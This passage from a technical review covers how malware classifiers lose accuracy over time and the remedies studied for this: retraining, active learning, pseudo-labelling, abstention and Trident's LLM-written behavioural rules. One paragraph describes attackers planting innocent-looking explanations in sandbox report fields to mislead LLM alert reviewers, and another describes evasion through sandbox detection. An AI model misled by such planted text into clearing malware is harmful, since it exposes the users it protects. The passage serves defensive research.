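Revmob and Dnotua hardly changed, while Airpush and Kuguo changed so much that their own early apps were poor training data. Later Kuguo apps resembled early Dowgin apps more than early Kuguo ones. A file's family is therefore an unreliable guide to whether a model's training data included similar files. Dnotua was unlike the other families, since no model trained on one of them caught more than about 1% of its apps. But a model trained on Dowgin and not Kuguo would have detected most later Kuguo apps, even though they would count as a new family.

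Kalný and colleagues examined the six largest Windows families in EMBER2024. For each family, they trained a small decision tree on two months of data to separate its files from benign files using ten features. They tested the tree on the next two months, then repeated the process with newer data. Accuracy stayed at around 98% for four families (Berbew, Cosmu, Expiro and XMRig). For Wacatac, it fell to 60% in the middle of the year, even though the tree had trained on the preceding two months.

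The researchers also measured how much the trees' rules changed from one window to the next, hoping a large change would predict a drop in accuracy. It did for some families but not for others. For one measure of change, the correlation with the later change in accuracy was 0.8 for Wacatac and −0.85 for Cosmu. Each family had only a handful of windows, so even correlations this large may be due to chance.

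Another weakness is that Kalný and colleagues ordered the files by compile timestamp, after removing about 10% with implausible values. Raff and Kapoor found such timestamps a poor guide to age in the same dataset, so many of the remaining files are probably in the wrong window. This would mix old and new versions of a family and could make real changes look smaller or more erratic.

Other studies of change within families are also limited. According to Kalný and colleagues, a 2012 study found no significant drift within the families it covered, with the caveat that it covered few families and only static features. In *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis*, Jurečková and Jureček (2026) detected change in six Windows families with 92.08% accuracy by comparing rules learned from older and newer versions. They made the newer versions with software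 that alters existing malware, so they knew exactly when each family had changed. The result shows that the method can detect artificial changes, but not how quickly real families change.

### Unreliable family names

All of these comparisons depend on family names, which mostly come from scanners. For BODMAS, a security company's scripts derived the names from several vendors' verdicts, and analysts labelled only about 1% of the malware by examining it themselves. Such names can change. When Dambra and colleagues looked up 239,417 Windows files again 54 days after they finished collecting them, 9.7% had a different family name.

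Some names don't refer to a family. Dambra and colleagues removed 86 such names, including "testsample" and "dllinject". Yang and colleagues found 8,417 files in an earlier EMBER dataset under the family name "high", apparently from the scanner verdict "Malicious (High Confidence)". *DeepOrigin* (Cordonsky, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2018) presents a model trained to tell known families from new ones, and describes two of its 14 known families, Delf and Blocker, as generic names. Wacatac may be a similar case, since Microsoft's scanner gives that name to a wide range of files that its machine-learning models flag. If so, the drop to 60% could reflect a change in which programs received the name rather than a change in any one program.

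Generic names can make new malware look old, because an unfamiliar program may get a name that was already in the training data. A known family can also look new if it has more than one name. Saul and colleagues use a file from the Fynloski family as an example of how hard new families are to detect. Their static model gave it a score of only 0.36, and they suggest that the model missed it because the training month had no Fynloski files. But Fynloski is another name for DarkComet, a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, and the training month did include files labelled "darkkomet", so the model may well have missed a new variant of a family that was already in its training data.

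Naming errors would have to be large to overturn the BODMAS result. New families would account for half of the rise in Saul and colleagues' test only if about 27% of the September misses attributed to seen families actually belonged to new ones. That is well above the 9.7% of files that changed family in Dambra and colleagues' check. Such a high rate is still possible, because the files a classifier misses may also be the ones scanners find hardest to name.

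The share of new families also depends on how researchers collected the files. In the Transcendent dataset, families that were absent in 2014 steadily replaced older ones over the next four years. APIGraph, which covers the same years, showed no clear trend. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow and colleagues rebuilt Transcendent from the apps available in its source archive in 2019 and again from those available in 2025. The 2025 versions had more malware from old families in 2017 and 2018. The researchers attribute this to old malware reappearing, and their industry partners confirmed that they still see it in circulation.

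### Changes in benign software

New benign apps contributed little to the decline in the *Drift Forensics* study. The researchers trained a third model that received each month's new malware but not its new benign apps, and that model did almost as well as the one that received both.

Benign files caused more problems on Windows. Yang and colleagues tested a model trained on SOREL-20M, a public collection of almost 20 million Windows files from 2017 to 2019, with a threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1%. On the BODMAS dataset, the rate was 0.24% in December 2019, 2.14% in January 2020 and 4.82% in February, then 0.13% in March. The rate fell without retraining, so the cause was probably an unusual batch of benign software rather than the model's age. The problem was hard to see in F1, which was 0.957 in February, almost the same as in September, when the false positive rate was 0.08%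 and the main problem was missed malware.

### Authors who test their work

Malware also changes in ways that evade scanners, because many malware writers test drafts against scanners and release only those that pass. Suppose they write 1,000 drafts, scanners flag 900, and they release the 100 that pass. A classifier would flag 950 of the 1,000 drafts. If its mistakes are unrelated to the scanners', it still catches 95 of the 100 released. If 40 of its 50 misses are among those 100, it catches only 60, and its miss rate is 40% on released malware compared with 5% on all drafts.

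This kind of testing lowers detection even on a classifier's first day of use. It can also cause detection to decline over time, because scanners keep improving and malware authors keep changing their malware to avoid what scanners currently recognise. A frozen classifier that relies on similar features would gradually lose the evidence it depends on.

Malware authors who respond in this way would mostly edit programs they already have, so we would expect much of the decline to come from families that were in the classifier's training data. The BODMAS results fit that explanation, but they also fit less deliberate causes, such as a new compiler version or a surge in one family that is hard to detect. BODMAS does not record which files malware authors had tested.

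### AI-written malware

AI coding tools could speed up both kinds of drift by making it easier to rewrite an existing program and for new authors to create a new family. Saul and colleagues predict that attacks will probably grow in scale and sophistication as attackers adopt AI, but this can't be tested with the breakdowns by family. Transcendent's data end in 2018 and BODMAS's in September 2020, before AI coding tools were in wide use. EMBER2024 is more recent, but Kalný and colleagues did not separate AI-written programs from others.

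Malware that rewrites itself, such as the worm Allaple, existed long before language models could write code. A language model that rewrote the malware's source code could change much more of the file without changing what the program does when it runs, so static classifiers would probably lose more accuracy than behavioural ones.

Two indirect signs suggest that malware has not yet changed beyond recognition. Microsoft's count of new malware files blocked each day rose by only about 4% between its 2025 and 2026 reports, though the count excludes files that Microsoft missed. Saul and colleagues generated behavioural rules from malware first seen in 2026, and these rules caught 93.9% of 589 other malicious files from that year, close to the 94.2% their earlier rules caught on BODMAS. However, the rules and the test files came from the same period, and the researchers did not identify which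 files, if any, AI had written.

A direct measurement would compare how well one frozen classifier, at a fixed false positive rate, detects AI-written and human-written malware from the same families and months. Sorting the files into these two groups would be hard, because researchers can rarely tell from a finished program whether a person or an AI wrote its source code. They could start with cases where investigators have recovered the author's prompts, or where the program calls a language model as it runs. These cases might not represent AI-written malware as a whole, since careful authors would leave fewer traces.

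## Retraining, abstaining and using behaviour to slow the decline

A company that runs a classifier can retrain it on newer files, withhold verdicts that rest on weak evidence, or add evidence that changes more slowly than a file's bytes. In experiments, all of these have slowed the classifier's decline, but they take up analysts' time, leave some files undecided or need a lot of computing.

### Retraining every month

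The simplest remedy is to add all of the past month's files to the training set, train the model again and reset its threshold. When Canale retrained monthly on the BODMAS Windows programs, the detection rate stayed between 96% and 99.5%. Without retraining, the model caught 97–99% of malware from known families, but only 70–96% of malware from families it had not trained on. The share of each month's malware that came from those new families grew from 1.3% to 18%. Monthly retraining helps because it adds each new family to the training set after the family's first month.

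The gain is larger on Android, where monthly retraining raised DREBIN's AUT from 0.50 to 0.79 in Kan and colleagues' four-year test.

Both experiments rely on every file having a correct label by the time the model retrains. In practice labels arrive late, which lowered the detection rate of Miller and colleagues' classifier by 19 percentage points, so a company should expect a smaller gain than in these experiments.

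A company can save computation by retraining only when the files have changed. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared models that were never retrained, retrained on a fixed schedule, or retrained when an alarm signalled drift. The best alarm learns the region of feature space where most files lie, then tracks the ratio of files outside it to files inside. Across 20 combinations of malware families, models retrained after alarms were only slightly less accurate than those retrained on a fixed schedule, and they were retrained far less often.

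The alarm needs no labels, though the retraining it triggers does. The alarm could also miss a change in what familiar features mean, because the files would still lie in the usual region. Canale also recommends monitoring how many files the threshold flags, which needs no labels either. A sudden rise can reveal many false positives even when the AUC is still almost perfect.

### Labelling a chosen few

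Active learning reduces the number of labels that retraining needs. Each month, an algorithm picks a small number of new files, analysts label them, and the model is retrained with those files added. The usual method is uncertainty sampling, which picks the files whose scores are closest to the boundary between benign and malicious.

Yang and colleagues tried this on BODMAS, using labels for 1% of each month's files. Saul and colleagues report that these labels made the model much more resistant to drift, and that picking files at random worked about as well as more elaborate methods. When they repeated the random version on their own selection of BODMAS files, average detection rose from 93.6% to 95.8% and the false positive rate fell from 0.10% to 0.08%. The retrained model missed 4.2% of malware on average, about the same as the frozen model in its first nine months, before its sharp decline,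 so the new labels seem to have prevented most of the loss.

One per cent of those files is about 66 a month. If characterising a malicious program takes the estimated ten hours, labelling them all would occupy about four analysts full-time. Deciding only whether each file is malicious or benign takes much less work, and at the 80 reviews a day that Miller and colleagues simulated, the month's files could be reviewed in one day.

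Android models need more help to stay accurate. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a classifier on apps from 2012 and found that, without new labels, it missed an average of 38% of malware over the following years. They compared several kinds of active learning on the same dataset, called APIGraph, and on a newer one, where they trained the first model on apps from 2019. The table shows the share of malware missed by their own method and by a linear model with uncertainty sampling, which was usually the best existing method. False positive rates were below 1% in every case.

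| Labels a month | Linear model, 2013–2018 | Chen and colleagues' method, 2013–2018 | Linear model, 2020–2021 | Chen and colleagues' method, 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 48.8% | 27.7% |
| 100 | 15.4% | 13.7% | 43.1% | 27.4% |
| 200 | 14.1% | 9.4% | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| 400 | 12.9% | 7.8% | 34.7% | 21.5% |

On the older dataset, most of the benefit comes from the first 50 labels a month, which cover about 1% of the apps. On the newer dataset, the better method still misses a fifth of malware even with 400 labels a month.

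Chen and colleagues train a neural network to position apps so that members of one malware family are as close together as possible, different malware families are fairly near each other, and benign apps are far from all of them. A new family should then land closer to other malware than to benign apps. To choose apps for labelling, the method compares each new app with its nearest neighbours in the training set. If the neighbours' labels conflict with the model's prediction for the app, the method selects it for an analyst to review.

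The neighbour method addresses a weakness of uncertainty sampling, which passes over files the model confidently misclassifies. In June 2014, both models missed every app from a ransomware family called Mecor, which made up 47% of the malware they missed. Uncertainty sampling picked no Mecor apps for the rest of the year, and the linear model's F1 stayed low. The neighbour method picked some in June, and its F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.94 in July. The published figures imply roughly 60 Mecor apps among about 4,900 that month, so 200 random picks would probably have included two or three as well.

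A later comparison reversed the ranking of the methods. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025), in *ADAPT*, removed duplicate apps from both datasets and allowed 50 labels a month. The table again shows the share of malware missed.

| Method | 2013–2018 apps | 2020–2021 apps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees, random choice | 24.2% | 47.7% |
| Gradient-boosted trees, uncertainty sampling | 15.8% | 29.0% |
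| Chen and colleagues' method | 17.2% | 40.3% |

Trees with plain uncertainty sampling missed the least malware and raised the fewest false alarms on both datasets. Random choice did much worse, unlike on BODMAS. The share of malware in each dataset probably explains much of this difference. More than half of Saul and colleagues' files are malicious, so 66 random picks include about 38 malicious programs. In the two Android test sets, only 7% and 4% of apps are malicious, so 50 random picks include between two and four.

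The size of the gain from uncertainty sampling is less clear. As a reference, Alam and colleagues also retrained the trees with true labels for every new app. This model missed 41.2% of the 2020–2021 malware, compared with 29.0% for the one that received 50 labels a month, even though a model trained with every label should be hard to beat. Their published procedure retrains on only the original training year and the latest month's apps, which may have weakened the reference model.

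Chen and colleagues warn that attackers could also exploit active learning by submitting apps designed to attract an analyst's attention. Even if the analyst labelled them correctly, these apps could shift the model's decision boundary so that it misses other malware.

### Learning from the model's own verdicts

Pseudo-labelling needs no analysts after the initial training. The model labels new files itself, then retrains on the labels it is most confident about. This can reinforce the model's own errors, a problem researchers call self-poisoning. If the model confidently labels a new password stealer as benign, that file enters the training set with the wrong label, and retraining makes the model even more confident that such programs are harmless.

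DroidEvolver, an Android detector that updates itself this way, shows how the problem can stay hidden. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) ran it for two years. Its performance was mediocre but stable until the last four months, when it deteriorated as bad labels accumulated. Alam and colleagues tested an improved version on Windows programs, and it wrongly flagged 15% of the benign files in BODMAS and 25% of those in EMBER. Another self-updating model wrongly flagged 92% of EMBER's benign files.

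ADAPT, the method that Alam and colleagues propose, tries to limit self-poisoning by using a different confidence threshold for each class. On the APIGraph apps, the trees had to be 97% confident to label an app benign but only 70% confident to label it malicious. The reasoning is that malware often imitates benign software, while benign developers have no reason to make their apps look malicious. Each month the thresholds move towards the model's average confidence in that class:

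new threshold = *λ* × average confidence + (1 − *λ*) × old threshold,

where *λ* is between 0 and 1. With *λ* = 0.5, an old threshold of 0.70 and an average confidence of 0.80, the new threshold is 0.75.

ADAPT then makes altered copies of the training files by replacing some of their feature values with those of other files in the same class. It keeps a copy only if the current model still gives it the original label. It also blends pairs of files, which makes the model less overconfident. Finally, ADAPT retrains the model on the original labelled files, the newly labelled ones and these artificial ones. The table shows the results for gradient-boosted trees.

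| Test files | Malware missed, frozen | Malware missed, ADAPT | Malware missed, true labels | Benign flagged, frozen | Benign flagged, ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android, 2020–2021 | 65.6% | 56.6% | 41.2% | 0.66% | 0.24% |
| Android, 2013–2018 | 42.7% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 0.97% | 2.26% |
| Windows, BODMAS | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.30% | 0.24% |
| Windows, EMBER | 11.4% | 8.7% | 10.1% | 3.58% | 4.45% |

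The model missed less malware on all four datasets. False alarms fell on BODMAS and the newer Android apps but rose on the other two, so lowering the frozen model's threshold might have achieved some of the same gain there. On the older Android apps, false alarms rose because the model kept labelling benign apps as malicious and training on those labels, which got worse after about four years.

On the newer Android apps, a few real labels also achieved much more than ADAPT alone. ADAPT without analysts missed 56.6% of the malware, while uncertainty sampling with 50 labels a month missed 29.0%. Combining the two reduced this only slightly, to 27.8%.

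### Withholding weak verdicts

A classifier can also abstain when a file is too unlike its training data. Transcend (2017) and its successor, Transcendent, do this by comparing each file with past examples of the predicted class.

The check starts with a score for how poorly a file fits its predicted class. For a linear model such as DREBIN, a file fits poorly if it lies close to the boundary between malicious and benign. The method then calculates a p-value:

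*p* = (past examples of the class that fit no better than the new file) / (all past examples of the class).

If the model classifies an app as malicious, and only 30 of 1,000 past malicious apps fit the class as poorly, the app's p-value is 0.03. If the cut-off for the malicious class is 0.10, the p-value is too low, so the system withholds the verdict and sets the app aside for an analyst or another tool. Each class has its own cut-off, set by a search on the training data.

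The original Transcend trains a new model for every training example, so that it can score each example with a model trained without it. Barbero and colleagues estimated that this would take 1.9 years of processor time on their data. One version of Transcendent divides the data into ten parts and trains ten models, each leaving out a different part. Its calibration takes about 36 hours. The system accepts a verdict if most of the ten checks pass.

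Barbero and colleagues trained DREBIN on Android apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years. They chose cut-offs that gave the best F1 on the kept verdicts while withholding fewer than 15%. The AUT was between 0.44 and 0.48 without abstaining, and between 0.76 and 0.95 on the kept verdicts, with the ten-model version scoring highest. The system withheld an average of 26 verdicts a day, which is about a fifth of the apps, given Barbero and colleagues' figure of about 20 a day for 15%. The share withheld rose each year as the apps changed.

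The gain from abstaining is smaller than it looks because a malicious app whose verdict is withheld counts as neither caught nor missed. Suppose a model catches 50 of 100 malicious apps and the system withholds its verdicts on 45 of the others. The measured detection rate rises from 50% to 91% (50 of 55), but the model has still caught only 50 apps. The benefit depends on what happens to the apps set aside.

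Most of the apps whose verdicts were withheld are probably benign ones that the model had judged correctly. At 26 a day, the system withheld about 39,000 verdicts over the four years, but DREBIN made only about 16,500 errors in Kan and colleagues' test on almost the same apps. Barbero and colleagues write that two versions of the system withheld only wrong verdicts, because F1 on the withheld apps was zero. But F1 ignores benign apps that a model correctly passes, so it can be zero even when most of the verdicts are right.

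Cut-offs based on the model's probabilities worked much worse, with AUTs between 0.39 and 0.53 on the verdicts that were kept. This is puzzling for a single linear model, because an app farther from the boundary has both a higher probability and a higher p-value, so both methods rank the apps in a predicted class in the same order. The difference presumably comes from where the search placed the cut-offs.

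Abstaining can be combined with active learning, since the apps set aside are natural candidates for labelling. Chen and colleagues used low p-values to choose 200 apps a month to label for a linear model. The model missed 16.2% of the malware, slightly more than the 14.1% it missed with ordinary uncertainty sampling.

### How Trident uses behaviour

The remedies so far keep the same features and adjust the model or its verdicts. Trident, from Saul and colleagues, adds behavioural evidence, which should stay useful for longer than static features.

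Saul and colleagues downloaded sandbox reports on the BODMAS programs from VirusTotal and removed any verdicts and results of static analysis. They then built and ran the system in five steps:

1. Google's Gemini 3 Pro read the reports on 4,307 malicious programs from the training month. For each program, it wrote rules describing behaviour that set the program apart from benign software. This produced 13,998 rules.
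2. The researchers ran the rules on that month's files and dropped any that fired on even one of 7,006 benign programs. They also dropped rules that didn't run properly or failed to match the program they came from. This left 8,648.
3. A clustering algorithm grouped rules with similar names, because Gemini had often described the same behaviour many times. The result was 2,396 groups, most of them containing a single rule.
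4. The rules pass a new file as benign if none of them match and flag it if more than six groups match. Anything in between is uncertain.
5. A majority vote combines the rules' verdict, a frozen static model and Gemini's own reading of the report. If the rules are uncertain and the other two disagree, the static model's score decides, with a stricter threshold if Gemini considers the file benign.

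To save money, Trident queries Gemini about a file only when the rules and the static model disagree. This tie-break determines just 1.2% of verdicts.

The second step matters because a language model can easily mistake unusual behaviour for malicious behaviour. Gemini flagged one benign program partly because it changed the computer's internet proxy settings. A rule based on that behaviour fired on 158 of the benign programs, or 2.3%, so the filter would reject the rule. But a rule that fires on no benign files in one month can still fire on some later. With thousands of rules, these rare errors add up, and the rules alone wrongly flagged 1.6% of benign files in the test months.

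| Method | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 94.2% | 1.60% |
| Rules, with Gemini deciding uncertain cases | 93.6% | 0.24% |
| Frozen static model | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| Static model retrained monthly with 1% of labels | 95.8% | 0.08% |
| Trident | 96.4% | 0.03% |

Trident had the best results on both measures without any new labels, and its F1 was 0.975 at both the start and end of the year. If 100 of 10,000 incoming files were malware, it would catch 96 of them and raise about three false alarms. The frozen static model would catch 94 and raise about ten.

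The 0.03% false positive rate is a rough estimate. The test months have about 34,000 benign files, so the rate is based on only about ten false alarms. Berlin and Saxe's method requires about 50,000 benign files to measure a rate this low to within half its value.

The rules were particularly useful on new malware families. With Gemini deciding the uncertain cases, in 11 of 12 months they missed fewer files from new families than the static model. The difference ranged from 39 percentage points in November 2019 to less than one in March 2020. Some of this advantage may come from the rules' higher false positive rate. On known families, the rules missed more malware than the static model in the first eight months and less in the last four.

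Behavioural features alone do not explain the stability. Saul and colleagues also trained Neurlux, an existing neural network, on the same reports, and it did slightly better than the rules in the first six months but worse in the last six. Saul and colleagues suggest that Gemini's general knowledge keeps it from writing rules based on coincidences. In one sandbox dataset, for example, the word "Spotify" appeared in 3% of files, all of them malicious. An ordinary classifier would learn to treat the word as a sign of malware, but a language model can recognise it as the name of a music service.

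### Did Gemini already know the malware?

Gemini's training data also pose a problem for the test. They run to January 2025, and the BODMAS malware dates from 2019 and 2020, so they may include information about these programs.

To check this, Saul and colleagues collected nearly 5,000 malicious programs first seen in 2026, from 520 families. A newer Gemini version with the same training cut-off wrote rules from 4,307 of them, and the researchers tested the rules on the other 589. The rules caught 93.9% of those, with a margin of error of about two points, which is about the same as on BODMAS.

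This is good evidence that Gemini can write useful rules for malware it has never read about. It is weaker evidence for Trident as a whole, because the researchers tested only the rules. They also had no benign files from 2026 and filtered the rules against older ones, so the false positive rate on current software is unknown.

The check also doesn't show whether Trident resists drift. On BODMAS, the model wrote its rules from malware dated September 2019 or earlier, but it had been trained on data from later years. That training might have led it to favour behaviour that remained common in 2020. The 2026 test can't settle this, because its rules and test files came from the same period. A clean test would freeze a set of rules today and run it on malicious and benign programs that first appear a year from now.

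### Slow sandboxes and silent programs

Trident needs a sandbox report on every file, which can take five minutes or more to produce. At five minutes each, the 172,612 Windows programs that one security company collected on one day in 2015 would require about 600 sandboxes running around the clock. Saul and colleagues therefore expect a company to use faster methods on the easy files first.

A report is also useless if the program does nothing in the sandbox. Most of the malware that the rules missed had very short reports because it had detected the sandbox or crashed. The static model can still analyse such files, which is one reason the combination works better than either part. But a program that both hides its code and stays inactive in a sandbox could get past all three votes.

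Attackers could also try to mislead the language model, since they choose the file names and command lines that appear in a report. Canale tested this on language models that review security alerts. An attacker wrote innocent explanations into such fields and revised them after each verdict. Of the attacks it had not already dismissed, a small Gemini model dismissed 56% within eight attempts, while the larger Gemini 4 dismissed 17% within four. Trident's vote offers some protection, because a misled Gemini cannot clear a file that both the rules and the static model flag.

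### From sandboxes to real machines

Sandbox results may also be a poor guide to how well a behavioural classifier works on people's own computers. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*. They used about a million behaviour records, covering 26,000 programs, that an antivirus company had collected from customers' machines. The malicious programs had got past the company's earlier defences and infected real computers.

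| Training records | Test records | Detection rate at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | about 95% |
| Sandbox | Real machines | about 17% |
| Real machines | Real machines | about 49% |

Detection fell from 95% to 17% partly because the files were harder to classify. Security products block most malware with signatures and static models before it runs, so a behavioural detector has to classify only what is left. When Kaya and colleagues adjusted the mix of files to reflect this, detection fell to about 60%. The remaining 43-point drop presumably comes mostly from differences between sandboxes and real computers.

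One such difference is that much malware stops early when it detects a sandbox but runs normally on a real computer. Classifiers trained on sandbox records learn to treat a very short record as a sign of malware, which doesn't help them detect the same malware on real computers. Trident's rules, by contrast, miss malware that produces a short report, because the report contains nothing for them to match.

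Kaya and colleagues found that abstaining on unfamiliar records did not help enough, partly because it also rejected many benign programs. Training the model to give consistent verdicts on different records of the same program, along with other changes, raised detection from 17% to 22% for models trained on sandbox records and from 49% to 52% for models trained on records from real machines. Training on records from real machines helped far more, but few organisations besides antivirus companies can collect them.

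These results do not contradict Trident's, because Trident uses sandbox reports both to write its rules and to judge new files. The results would apply directly if a company ran the rules on customers' computers to stop a program as it acts. Saul and colleagues measured Trident's 96.4% detection rate on BODMAS malware in general. Even in a sandbox, the rate could be much lower on the harder files that signatures and static models fail to stop.
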